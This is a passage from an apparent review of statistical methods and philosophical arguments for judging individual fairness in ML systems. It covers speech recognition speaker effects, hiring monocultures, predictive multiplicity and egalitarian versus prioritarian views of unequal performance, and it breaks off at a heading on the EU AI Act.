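A common choice is the beta-binomial model, which assumes that people's true accuracies follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. It also assumes that each person's number of correct labels is binomial, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends models of this type over error bars based on the normal distribution when a test has fewer than a few hundred examples. Those error bars can fail badly for individuals. For example, someone with 20 correct labels out of 20 gets an estimated standard error of zero.

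In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) combine up to four beta curves. They studied prompt wordings instead of people, estimating how a language model's accuracy varied from one wording to another. From 300 answers to questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, their estimated distribution was off by 3.68 points on average, compared with 8.53 for an existing method that uses the same data. Across all their tests of this kind, the error was 46% lower on average. Their model doesn't account for some questions being harder than others, so if an evaluator applied it to people, someone with unusually difficult examples would look badly served.

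### Models with a term for each speaker

A regression model can separate the effect of difficult examples from the effect of the speaker. Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021), in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, introduced one for automatic speech recognition, which converts speech to text. Their outcome is the number of word errors in each clip:

log(expected errors) = log(number of words) + group effect + speaker effect + effects of other features

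The group effect is a fixed number for each group, such as men or women. Each speaker's effect is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, which is estimated along with the model's other parameters. A model with both fixed and random effects is called a mixed-effects model.

An analysis that omits the speaker effect treats 50 clips from one unusual speaker as 50 independent pieces of evidence about a group. Liu and colleagues simulated two groups with no real difference, each with 100 speakers and 5,000 clips, and set σ to 0.4. Bootstrapping individual clips wrongly found a significant difference in 42.6% of simulations. The mixed-effects model did so in 5.2%, close to the 5% expected from a 95% interval.

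They then compared men and women on LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded audiobooks with two test sets. Ignoring speakers, men had significantly fewer errors than women on one set and significantly more on the other. Neither difference was significant with the speaker effect included. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Fairness in Large Audio Language Models via Semantic-Aware Bias Estimation*, found the same with Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts speech:

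| Test set | Speakers | Men's error rate ÷ women's, no speaker effect | With speaker effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-Clean | 40 | 0.72 (0.66 to 0.79) | 0.78 (0.60 to 1.01) |
| Test-Other | 33 | 1.16 (1.09 to 1.24) | 1.13 (0.88 to 1.45) |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. Adding the speaker effect barely changed the ratios but made the intervals much wider, so 40 speakers are too few to tell whether there is a gender gap. Adding a numerical summary of each sentence's meaning brought the ratio on Test-Other close to 1, at 1.02. Liu attributes the apparent gender gaps largely to individual speakers and to differences in what they read, which is a stronger conclusion than the evidence supports.

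For individual fairness, the main result is the speaker effect, which these studies treat as a nuisance to control for. Its standard deviation, σ, measures how much speakers differ after the model has removed noise and the other effects. With a σ of 0.4, a speaker one standard deviation above the average has about 1.5 times the typical number of errors (e^0.4). An emotion classifier would need a similar model for the odds of a correct label, with an effect for each emotion and one for each speaker. This would also reduce the problem of missing emotions, since the model would compare a speaker who is never angry with its predictions for the other emotions.

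The model requires more assumptions. It treats a speaker as equally easy or hard to recognise in every emotion, unless the evaluator adds separate effects for each combination of speaker and emotion. It also assumes that speaker effects follow a normal distribution, so it would fit badly if the system failed completely for a small cluster of people. And it shrinks its estimates of individual speaker effects towards zero.

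### Resampling people instead of examples

A simpler way to account for speakers is to bootstrap whole people. The evaluator draws N people at random, with replacement, from the N in the test set and computes the metric on all of their examples. The evaluator repeats this perhaps 1,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results. The method assumes that there are many people and that they are independent of one another, but it allows any pattern of similarity within a person's examples.

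Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, compared resampling individual clips with resampling whole blocks of clips, where a block could be all the clips from one speaker. They simulated differences between speech recognition systems on 3,000 clips in blocks of 30. When clips in the same block had a correlation of 0.4, 95% intervals from resampling clips contained the true difference only 41.2% of the time, compared with 95.9% for resampling blocks. At a correlation of 0.05, intervals from resampling clips still contained it only 78.1% of the time. On recordings of real meetings, resampling blocks made the interval more than twice as wide as resampling clips did.

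*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports that resampling clips is still the normal practice, which affects how to read the enrolment results. Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller don't say what they resampled to get their intervals for pooled UAR. But on the two-class child task, the baseline's scores have a standard deviation of 0.115 across 25 children, so the mean over speakers has a standard error of 0.115/√25 = 0.023. The resulting interval is about four times as wide as the one they report for pooled UAR. The gain from enrolment is therefore clear for these 25 children but less certain for others. A proper test would need the change in each child's score.

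Bootstrapping over people leaves the noise in each person's score, so a measure of spread still needs correcting for it in every resample. One correction per resample is enough, because each person keeps the same examples and resampling adds no new noise to their score. The bootstrap can't give a valid interval for the minimum, because no resample can contain a score below the lowest one observed.

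In *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) explain that more clips can't replace more speakers when comparing groups, because extra clips make each speaker's score more precise but leave the real differences between speakers unchanged. They calculate that a study needs about 35 speakers per group to detect a 10-point difference in error rate between two groups when speakers' error rates have a standard deviation of 15 points. To estimate how well a system works for one particular person, though, only more examples from that person help.

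Herron and colleagues advise removing speakers whose error rates are more than three standard deviations from the mean, so that a few unusual people don't distort a group's average. Some speakers in their data had more errors than words. But an evaluator studying individual fairness most needs to examine these outliers. With enough words from each of them, chance is unlikely to explain their error rates.

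Training adds another source of chance. Developers usually start training from random settings and present the examples in random order, so two runs of the same procedure produce different models. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* notes that a bootstrap of test clips misses this variation. It cites a study of toxic-text classifiers in which the random starting point alone could move a model from the best to the worst trade-off between fairness and performance. An evaluator can check for this by training the model several times and seeing whether the same people score badly each time.

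## What can be tested when each person receives only one decision?

A lender decides once whether to approve an applicant, so its accuracy for that person is either 0 or 1. The lender often never learns which, because an applicant who gets no loan can't show that they would have repaid it. An auditor who wants to know how the system treats individuals therefore needs more decisions from other sources, such as other tasks, other systems that judge the same person, retrained copies of the model or similar applicants.

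### Averaging over many tasks

Kearns, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2019), in *Average Individual Fairness*, assume that each person faces many classification problems. An online advertiser, for example, might predict whether each user wants a car loan, a degree course, a new phone and so on. A person's error rate is then the share of tasks on which the classifiers get that person wrong:

error(x) = Pr over tasks (the label for person x is wrong)

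The definition requires nearly everyone to have about the same error rate. For some common rate γ, a tolerance α and a small share of exceptions β,

Pr over people (|error(x) − γ| > α) ≤ β

With 20 tasks, a common error rate of 0.20 and a tolerance of 0.05, the classifiers may make between three and five mistakes about each person. This is equal-performance fairness with tasks in place of clips, and it also works for false positive or false negative rates.

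The training algorithm is a game between two components, a Learner and an Auditor. Each person in the training data has a weight. In every round, the Auditor raises the weights of people whose error rate is too high and lowers the weights of people whose error rate is too low. The Learner then retrains the classifier for each task, using any standard method that can weight some people's errors more heavily than others'. The final system mixes the classifiers from all the rounds.

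Each weight is attached to a person rather than a task, so a developer can reuse the weights to train a classifier for a new task. The classifiers also take a person's features as input, so they can label people who weren't in the training data. *Average Individual Fairness* proves that people's error rates stay nearly equal for new tasks and new people if the training data contain enough people and tasks, and if the new ones come from the same distributions.

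The experiment used 200 neighbourhoods in place of people, with 50 tasks. Making their error rates more equal raised the overall error. For a dataset of that size, the theoretical guarantees don't rule out any error rate. Each neighbourhood's measured error rate is also noisy, because with 50 tasks and a true error rate of 20%, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points.

The larger problem is that averaging gives every mistake the same weight. A wrongly refused mortgage counts the same as an unwanted phone advertisement, so a person could do badly on the one decision that matters and still have a typical error rate. Also, few lenders or employers have correct labels for dozens of comparable tasks per applicant.

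### Counting failures across systems

People can sometimes switch to another system when one fails them, but this doesn't help if every available system makes the same mistake. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) call this a systemic failure. They looked for such failures in 11 datasets covering three tasks, with three commercial systems per task from providers such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

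If the systems made mistakes independently, the chance that all three were wrong would be the product of their error rates. The observed share was higher on every dataset. These are six of them:

| Dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All wrong, if independent | All wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFNET, emotions in faces | 27.7%, 31.7%, 35.9% | 3.2% | 17.8% |
| FER+, emotions in faces | 15.6%, 31.6%, 32.3% | 1.6% | 6.6% |
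| DIGIT, spoken digits | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| FLUENT, spoken commands | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1.0% |
| IMDB, film reviews | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| WAIMAI, takeaway reviews | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

Across the 11 datasets, the rate of systemic failure ranged from 0.2% to 18.1%. It was often about half the error rate of the most accurate system, meaning that the other two systems also failed in about half of the cases where the best one did.

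Updates did little to reduce systemic failures, the examples that all three systems got wrong. Amazon's system made 303 fewer mistakes on WAIMAI in 2021 than in 2020. It corrected 78 systemic failures but made new mistakes on 78 examples that the other two systems already got wrong, so the total number of systemic failures didn't change. Across all the updates that improved a system, examples that both other systems got wrong made up 27% of those it could have corrected but only 10% of the improvement.

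Shared failures don't prove that the systems have a common flaw, because some examples are harder than others. Suppose three systems each have an error rate of 65% on the hardest quarter of examples and 5% on the rest, or 20% overall. Even if their mistakes are independent within each group, all three will be wrong on 6.9% of examples, compared with the 0.8% expected from multiplying their overall error rates. Toups and colleagues found that systemic failures on FER+ were more common when human raters disagreed about the emotion, but some occurred even when nearly all the raters agreed. They chose not to correct for difficulty, partly because what is hard for one kind of model may be easy for another or for a human.

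Human experts also fail on the same cases. On 656 photographs of skin lesions, Toups and colleagues found that two dermatologists' results coincided even more than two models' results did. But the overlap varied with skin tone only for the models. For the darkest skin, both models were wrong 8.2 percentage points more often than expected if their errors were independent, and for the lightest skin, slightly less often than expected.

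Each example in the commercial data is a single photograph, recording or text, so the results don't show whether the same person encounters failure repeatedly. Hiring records come closer to showing this.

### Rejected by every employer

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 3.4 million people who applied for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all of which used the same vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed, and a model recommended 58.2% of applicants per position on average. Employers typically rejected the others.

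Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any of them. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average rate, this would have happened to about one person in 6,000. Bommasani and colleagues calculate that applicants would need to apply for 25 positions to bring their risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

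This is partly because 42 models screened applicants for more than one company, so a rejection by one company guaranteed a rejection by any other that used the same model. The vendor also stored each person's game results and reused them for applications within the next 330 days, so one bad session could count against someone in all of those applications.

The researchers also computed what would have happened if everybody had applied for every position. Each person would have been recommended by at least one model.

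They contrast these results with a study that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large companies, where assuming that decisions were independent predicted the rate of universal rejection very accurately. The comparison may exaggerate the effect of algorithms because the applicants in that study were fictitious. Researchers usually give fictitious applicants similar qualifications, whereas real applicants differ in ways that many employers care about.

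The study can identify people whom the models repeatedly reject, but it can't show that these rejections are mistakes, because it doesn't test whether game results predict success at work.

Using different vendors may not solve the problem if their models make similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models from five companies rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, then compared some of the models' ratings with their own. The models' errors had a correlation of about 0.65, even between models from different companies, and more accurate models had more similar errors.

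They then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If all the firms used one model, 75% of applicants would get no interviews, however many firms there were. With 20 firms that each picked a model at random, about 20% got none. If the firms' rankings were independent, only 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would get none. Some of the 20% may have been unsuited to the job, and a sample of 60 résumés is small.

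Interviews are also only one stage of hiring. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) focuses on who ultimately gets a job. Kim and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that about the same number of people get jobs whether or not firms share an algorithm, because an applicant with several offers can accept only one. The number of people who get no interviews is therefore not a direct measure of how many end up without a job.

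### Retraining the same model

Even at one employer, an applicant's result can depend on which of several equally good models the employer uses. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, illustrate this with an example about predicting which of 100 people will reoffend from two yes-or-no features. Each combination of features describes 25 people, and only those with exactly one of the two features reoffend. No linear classifier, which adds up points for each feature, can label all four groups correctly. Four linear classifiers each label three groups correctly, and each mislabels a different group. All four are 75% accurate, but every person's label depends on which classifier a court adopts.

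Marx and colleagues measure this dependence in two ways. They start with the most accurate classifier and consider every other classifier of the same kind whose error rate is at most ε higher. Ambiguity is the share of people whose label would change under at least one of these alternatives. Discrepancy is the largest share whose labels would change under any single alternative. In the example, ambiguity is 100% and discrepancy is 50%, even when ε is zero.

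To calculate ambiguity on real data, they searched for the most accurate linear classifier that would give each person the opposite label. If that classifier's error rate was close enough to the best classifier's, the person's label was ambiguous. On the COMPAS records of criminal defendants, with a tolerance of one percentage point, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. Across eight datasets on criminal justice, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%.

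These are worst cases, because the search includes classifiers a developer is unlikely to produce. When Marx and colleagues trained 1,100 logistic regressions with different settings, they found an ambiguity of only 10% and a discrepancy of 7% on COMPAS. Retraining a few models can therefore show that someone's label is ambiguous, but even if those models agree, another equally accurate model might disagree.

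Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured how often ordinary retraining changes a person's label. They trained 101 models, each on a different random resample of the training data. If B₀ of the B models give a person one label and B₁ give the other, the person's self-consistency is

1 − 2B₀B₁/[B(B − 1)]

This is the probability that two randomly picked models agree. It is 1 if all 101 models agree and just under 0.5 if they split 51 to 50. A value below 0.7 means at least 19 models disagree with the majority.

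On COMPAS, with random forests, which combine many decision trees, about half of the people had a self-consistency below 0.7. For nearly a quarter, it was about 0.5, so their label was effectively random. Average error rates nevertheless differed little between racial groups.

Cooper and colleagues propose withholding a prediction when self-consistency is below a threshold such as 0.75. On census data used to predict high incomes, this reduced the error rate from 17% for a single model to 8% for the remaining predictions. The error rate for the people without a prediction would have been close to 40%. But on COMPAS, the rule would withhold predictions for almost half the people, and somebody would still have to decide their cases.

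Self-consistency across retrained models measures only how much a decision depends on chance variation in training, not whether the decision is accurate. If the data omit an important fact about someone, all 101 models may make the same wrong decision about that person.

The choice of language model can have similar consequences. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) reports that three models gave different final judgments on 39% of résumés. Models also differ in how their scores correspond to their decisions. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) asked language models to score résumés from 0 to 100 and to decide whether to shortlist them. The cutoff that best matched a model's own decisions ranged from 53 to 73 across models. If an employer switched models and kept the old cutoff, some applicants could get a different result with the same qualifications.

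### Searching for similar people who are treated differently

An auditor who has only one decision per person can compare each person with someone similar, following Dwork and colleagues' definition of individual fairness. A dataset may not contain a close match, so Maity, Xue and colleagues construct one in *Statistical inference for individual fairness* (2021).

Their test starts from a real person with a known outcome. It changes the person's features in small steps, each chosen to increase the model's loss, a measure of how badly its prediction fits the known outcome. A penalty discourages changes that would make the new person dissimilar to the original. The auditor then divides the loss for the altered person by the loss for the real one, and repeats this for n people. If the average ratio is S and the standard deviation is V, the test statistic is

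T = S − 1.645 × V/√n

T is a lower confidence bound on the average ratio. The auditor rejects the model as unfair if it exceeds 1.25. That threshold comes from the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. With enough data, a model whose true average ratio is 1.25 or less has at most a 5% chance of rejection.

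Maity and colleagues tried the test on four classifiers that predict whether somebody earns more than $50,000 a year, and repeated the experiment ten times:

| Classifier | UAR | Gap in error rates between men and women | Average T | Times rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 0.817 | 0.151 | 3.68 | 10 |
| Features related to race and gender removed | 0.825 | 0.147 | 1.66 | 9 |
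| Trained for group fairness | 0.800 | 0.001 | 5.71 | 10 |
| Trained for similar treatment | 0.765 | 0.074 | 1.02 | 0 |

Training for group fairness almost eliminated the gap between men and women but made the treatment of similar people less equal. The classifier trained for similar treatment passed every time but had the lowest UAR. It passed partly because its training used the same kind of similarity measure as the test.

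The choice of that measure is the main weakness. Maity and colleagues trained classifiers to predict race and gender from the other features, then treated people as identical if they differed only in the combinations of features that these classifiers relied on. Some of those features, such as working hours, may be legitimate reasons to predict a different income. In a simulation, a slightly wrong measure led the test to reject some models that relied heavily on a legitimate feature.

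The test also limits only the average ratio, so a few people could have very high ratios while the average stayed below 1.25. A high ratio may also reflect a harmless change. If the model's probability for the correct label falls from 0.99 to 0.95, a standard loss becomes five times as large, even though the predicted label hasn't changed. A second version of the test avoids this by comparing error rates, and it gave almost the same verdicts. Passing either version doesn't prove that a model is fair, because the search may miss the worst case. The search also needs access to the model's internal calculations, which outside auditors seldom have.

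Auditors of language models can avoid some of these difficulties by inventing similar applicants. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, created applicant profiles with known levels of competence and turned each into several résumés that differed in wording, structure and polish but gave the same evidence of competence. They had six open models choose between applicants. Llama-3.1-8B was the best at identifying the stronger applicant, but changing the presentation reversed 29.6% of its choices. For Mistral-7B, the figure was 41.4%, not far below the 50% expected from random choices. Both are small models from 2024, so these rates may not apply to current screening systems.

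A more traditional design varies the applicant's apparent race or gender. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) pairs fictitious Black and White applicants for real entry-level jobs, with 24,024 pairs for 6,006 postings. The average over all pairs measures only the gap between groups. An auditor interested in individuals would also need to check how much the difference varies from pair to pair, and to repeat each query in case the model's answers vary by chance.

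*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes a method for examining a single real decision. The auditor neutralises the features of an application that may reveal a protected characteristic, such as race, and checks whether the result changes. The auditor only needs to be able to submit applications to the system, and doesn't need a numerical measure of similarity. But the auditor still has to decide which features are proxies for race and which are relevant to the job, which takes much the same judgement as defining a similarity measure. The method also can't detect decisions that are arbitrary for reasons unrelated to a protected characteristic, such as the layout of a résumé.

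## When is unequal performance unfair?

Whether a gap in performance is unfair depends on what justice requires. Egalitarians object when some people are worse off than others. Prioritarians care most about benefiting people who are badly off, and sufficientarians want everyone to have enough. All three would often choose the same classifier, but they can disagree when helping the worst-served user makes someone else worse off.

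### One change, judged by three standards

Suppose a health app labels voice recordings "distressed" or "calm". It has three users, and chance-level UAR is 0.50. The developer has a current model and a new one, and could also give each user whichever works better for them. The last row is a deliberately degraded model:

| Version | Farid | Grace | Hugo | Mean | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
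| Current model | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| New model | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Better model for each user | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Degraded model | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |

The new model raises Hugo's score by 10 points and lowers Farid's by 15, so anyone who cares only about the average would keep the current model. Enrolment with one neutral sample had a similar effect, raising the worst-scoring child's score and lowering the best-scoring child's.

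An egalitarian has a reason to switch because doing so shrinks the gap from 0.40 to 0.15. The best case for equality is that all three users pay for the same service and none of them has done anything to deserve better recognition. In *Equality or Priority?* (1995), the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguishes two forms of this view. Telic egalitarians think inequality is bad in itself, however it arose. Deontic egalitarians object to it only when it involves wrongdoing, such as denying someone a fair share. A telic egalitarian regrets any gap between Farid and Hugo, while a deontic egalitarian may object only if the developer could avoid it.

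Prioritarians reject the comparison with Farid. Parfit defines their view as the claim that "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are". He compares the worse off to people high on a mountain, who would find it hard to breathe even if nobody were lower down. On this view, Hugo's problem is that the app is barely more accurate than chance for him, which would be just as bad if Farid had never installed it.

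A prioritarian still has to decide whether Hugo's 10-point gain outweighs Farid's 15-point loss. The isoelastic function moves from the plain average to concern for the worst-off alone as α increases, and it ranks the new model higher once α exceeds about 1.1. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) states the extreme version, maximin, for groups, where only the worst-off group's expected benefit counts. Applied to these three people, maximin ranks the new model above the current one as long as Farid stays above 0.55.

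Sufficientarians, of whom the philosopher Harry Frankfurt is the best known, believe that everyone should have enough and that inequality above that level doesn't matter. Egalitarians and prioritarians can accept the first claim, but the second is more controversial. Sufficientarianism fits many products well, because a tool that fails too often is useless or dangerous, while one that is right 95% of the time may be little better in practice than one that is right 90% of the time.

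The verdict on the new model depends heavily on where the minimum lies:

| Minimum UAR | Users who reach it, current model | Users who reach it, new model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.70 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.85 | 1 | 0 |

If the minimum is 0.70, the new model doesn't reduce the number of users below it, although it cuts Hugo's shortfall from 0.15 to 0.05. The theory doesn't set the minimum, so a developer has to work it out from what happens after a wrong label, for example whether a nurse also listens to the recording.

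The minimum also has to apply to individuals rather than group averages. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* requires only that each group's expected benefit exceed the threshold, and *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) explains the problem with such criteria. Suppose the minimum is 0.70. In one group, 95% of people score 0.71 and the rest score 0.40, so the average is just under 0.70 and the group fails. In another, 95% score 0.69 and the rest score 0.95, so the average is just over 0.70 and the group passes, even though nearly all its members are below the minimum.

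All three views are about how well people's lives go, and UAR is only a rough substitute for that. In Parfit's examples, each extra unit is an equal benefit no matter who gets it, but ten points of UAR may help one user far more than another. The person with the lowest score also may not be the worst off. Hugo might have an excellent doctor, while Farid might rely on the app because he has no other care.

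### The levelling-down objection

The degraded model achieves perfect equality by making Farid and Grace worse off without helping Hugo. A telic egalitarian has to say that this is an improvement in one respect. According to what Parfit calls the Levelling Down Objection, such a change is not just wrong overall but good in no respect. He gives a starker example, in which blinding sighted people would remove their advantage over the blind.

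Similar-treatment fairness has the same problem. *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* (Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that accepts only one person from a set of similar people. In a set of ten, the nine rejected people can complain of unfair treatment. The smallest change that satisfies the definition is to reject the accepted person too, which benefits nobody.

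Training a model for group fairness often makes it perform worse for some people without helping anyone else. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, attribute this to fairness measures that record only the gap between groups, not how well each group does. A training method can then close the gap by reducing performance for the better-served group. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that helping a disadvantaged group may involve losses for others, but they object to losses that help no one.

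The third row of the table helps separate the two kinds of loss. If the developer must use one model for everybody, Hugo may be able to gain only if Farid loses. But if the app can keep the current model for Farid and use the new one for Hugo, then moving Farid to the new model would lose him 15 points without helping Hugo. Someone who cared only about equality would still move him, because that would shrink the gap from 0.30 to 0.15. Prioritarians and sufficientarians would have no reason to move him. Assigning models in this way requires enough labelled recordings from each user to tell which model works better for them.

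One egalitarian reply is that equality is only one value among several, so egalitarians can agree that the degraded model is worse overall. Parfit (2012) considers this insufficient, because a moral theory can be right about which outcome is better overall and still be wrong about which facts make an outcome better.

In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, the philosopher Larry Temkin accepts that levelling down is better in one respect and attacks the assumption behind the objection. He calls it "the Slogan", the claim that one situation can't be better or worse than another in any respect unless it is better or worse for someone. Temkin thinks ideals of justice show that this is false. For example, it can seem unjust for the wicked to prosper more than the good, even if nobody is worse off because of it. He also cites Parfit's Non-Identity Problem. If a reckless policy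 changes who is born, the people born may have worse lives than others would have had, but the policy isn't worse for any of them, since they wouldn't have existed otherwise.

If Temkin is right, the objection does not defeat telic egalitarianism, but a developer still has little reason to release the degraded model. Temkin's view allows other values to outweigh equality, and every other consideration here counts against releasing the model.

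Deontic egalitarians can avoid the objection more simply, by holding that there is a reason to remove an inequality only when doing so helps the people who are worse off. This fits Hugo's complaint well, since he wants the developer to serve him better and gains nothing if Farid's app breaks.

Some changes that look like levelling down help the worst-off. If the app also decides whom a nurse calls first, Farid's distress reliably moves him up the queue, while Hugo waits even when his need is greater. Lowering Farid's score could get Hugo a call sooner, so even a prioritarian can object to the gap because of its effects. A gap matters more when users compete for something than when each uses the system independently.

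### When some people are harder to classify

Hugo's score might be low only because his recordings are difficult. His distress may be hard to hear, his microphone may be poor, or the labels on his recordings may be unreliable. Each possibility calls for a different response.

Unreliable labels can create a gap that doesn't exist in use. Suppose a classifier with two labels is truly right with probability a, and the test labels are wrong with probability e, independently of the classifier's mistakes. The evaluator counts the classifier as correct when both are right or both are wrong, so

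measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If the app's true accuracy is 0.90 for both men, but 5% of Farid's labels and 20% of Hugo's are wrong, their measured accuracies are 0.86 and 0.74. The app serves them equally well in this case, so the objection succeeds. Better labels would reveal this, but the measured gap would remain if the test only added recordings with equally bad labels.

The formula doesn't cover systematic mistakes. If raters regularly hear Hugo's distress as calm, a classifier trained on their labels can learn the same mistake. Hugo's measured score would then be high even though the app misses his distress.

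A weak or noisy signal is different because the app really does fail Hugo. He bears the failure whatever its cause, and missed distress is just as dangerous when the cause is a faint voice as when it is careless programming. This reply to the objection shows that the failure harms him, but not yet that it is unfair.

For sufficientarians, the cause makes no difference to whether Hugo has enough. Prioritarians give his interests the same weight either way, though a benefit that nobody can provide doesn't affect what the developer should do. Deontic egalitarians care about the cause. Parfit quotes Rawls's remark that if a situation is unalterable, "the question of justice does not arise". He also imagines someone about to share out resources equally when a gust of wind scatters them unequally. On some deontic views, nobody then has to redistribute them, because nobody acted unfairly. But developers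 have far more control than that person, because they choose the training data and recording conditions and decide whether to release the app to people it can't serve.

Luck egalitarians ask whether a disadvantage comes from bad luck or from a person's own choices. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) applies this view to machine learning. Hugo didn't choose his voice, but if he had declined to record samples that would have improved the app's accuracy, a luck egalitarian might accept the gap. Binns notes that critics find this too harsh, because some free choices, such as giving up a well-paid career to help others, shouldn't leave a person much worse off. Refusing to send a company recordings of oneself in distress may be another such choice.

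Even if luck fully explains a gap, it doesn't follow that everyone should score the same. Parfit points out that people have no special claim to keep a morally arbitrary advantage. Utilitarians agree, but they would redistribute only to increase total benefit. Hugo's bad luck therefore weakens Farid's objection to a change, but it doesn't determine which change to make.

Difficulty depends partly on the system. For example, a voice may be hard to classify because the training data contained few like it. Adjusting each person's score for difficulty and calling only the remainder unfair can therefore hide gaps that the system caused. If an evaluator adjusts for noise, pitch, accent and enough other features, Hugo becomes the only person with his combination, so his expected score equals his actual score and the gap disappears from the report. Adjusted scores can help a developer find a remedy,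 but the unadjusted score still shows how often the app fails him. If the developer can't raise that score, they can warn Hugo, have a person check his recordings or switch the feature off for him.

### What the dispute over individual fairness adds

Most of the academic dispute over individual fairness is about Dwork and colleagues' idea that similar people should be treated similarly. Some of the arguments are also relevant to equal-performance fairness.

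Binns argues that individual and group fairness don't conflict in principle because both can express the same moral assumptions. Suppose a college concludes that discrimination lowers one group's test scores by an average of 100 points. It can apply group fairness by requiring equal admission rates, or individual fairness by treating an applicant from that group with 1500 points as similar to an applicant from another group with 1600. In his view, apparent conflicts come from unstated disagreements about why the groups differ.

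This applies in part to per-person scores. If every user has the same score, every group has the same average, so the two ideals are compatible. But real systems fall short of both, and Speicher and colleagues showed that narrowing a gap between groups can increase inequality between individuals. Developers then have to choose between the two, even if they agree about the causes. Binns also argues that no statistical model treats people as unique, since it gives the same output to everyone with the same features. Per-person scores are more individual than such outputs, but they still average over occasions, so a good score for Hugo could hide that the app works well for him during the day and fails every night.

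In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, Fleisher (2021) argues that similar treatment is too weak to define fairness. The main argument uses two counterexamples. An admissions system rejects every applicant, and a risk-assessment system raises everyone's score by the same unjustified amount. Both treat similar people similarly, but the people affected could reasonably complain of unfairness.

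This objection applies fully to equal performance. An app that labels every recording "calm" has a UAR of 0.50 for each user, so its performance is equal even though it is useless. Fleisher's other main arguments apply in modified form. He argues that choosing a distance measure already takes moral judgement, so we can't use the definition to work out what fairness is. Equal-performance fairness avoids that choice, but someone must still decide which mistakes count. UAR gives missed distress and false alarms equal weight, which may be wrong for a health app. Fleisher also warns that people who judge similarity may share biases that don't average out, and the same is true of people who label emotions.

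Similar-treatment fairness can also be gamed, as Räz (2023), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, proves. The definition allows any change that moves no two people's scores further apart. Suppose an employer scores applicants from 0 to 1, then gives everyone between 0.40 and 0.50 a score of 0.40 and lowers all higher scores by 0.10. No two applicants move further apart, so the new scores still satisfy the definition. But the change can hurt one group more than another:

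| | Above 0.50 | Evenly spread from 0.40 to 0.50 | Below 0.40 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.05 |
| Group 2 | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0.03 |

Another version reverses the order of applicants within a range. A score of 0.60 becomes 0.40, 0.50 stays the same, and everyone above 0.60 loses 0.20. The less suitable applicant, who scored 0.50, now ranks above the one who scored 0.60, but again no two applicants' scores are further apart than before. Räz also shows that every possible classifier satisfies the definition if no two people have identical data and the distance measure treats any two different people as entirely dissimilar.

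These tricks work less well against equal-performance fairness, which is measured by comparing labels with the truth. If reversing the order produced wrong decisions, the affected people's scores would fall. But an evaluator could still game the result by choosing a favourable metric or leaving out users with few recordings. Räz recommends combining individual and group criteria, which also makes sense here when each person supplies few recordings.

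Ben-David and colleagues require an individual fairness criterion to compare people, since a wrong decision about one person may be only a mistake. A rejected university applicant has a stronger claim of unfairness if a friend with lower grades got in. Fleisher, by contrast, thinks rejecting everyone is unfair even though nobody does better than anyone else.

Ben-David and colleagues' second requirement is that a small, fixed set of cases must be enough to prove a violation, regardless of who else is in the data. Two similar applicants with different outcomes can prove a violation of similar treatment. Demographic parity doesn't meet this requirement, because adding more people could make the acceptance rates equal again. The researchers also want a criterion to identify who is mistreated, which Dwork and colleagues' definition doesn't do.

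Equal-performance fairness meets the first and last of these requirements, because it compares people and the person with the lower score is the one with the complaint. Whether it meets the second depends on what counts as a case. If a case is a person whose true score is known, Farid and Hugo are enough evidence. But if a case is a recording, each user is a small group of recordings, and no fixed number of them is enough because further recordings could close the gap. In practice, Hugo could offer only statistical evidence that the app works worse for him.

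### What the EU AI Act requires

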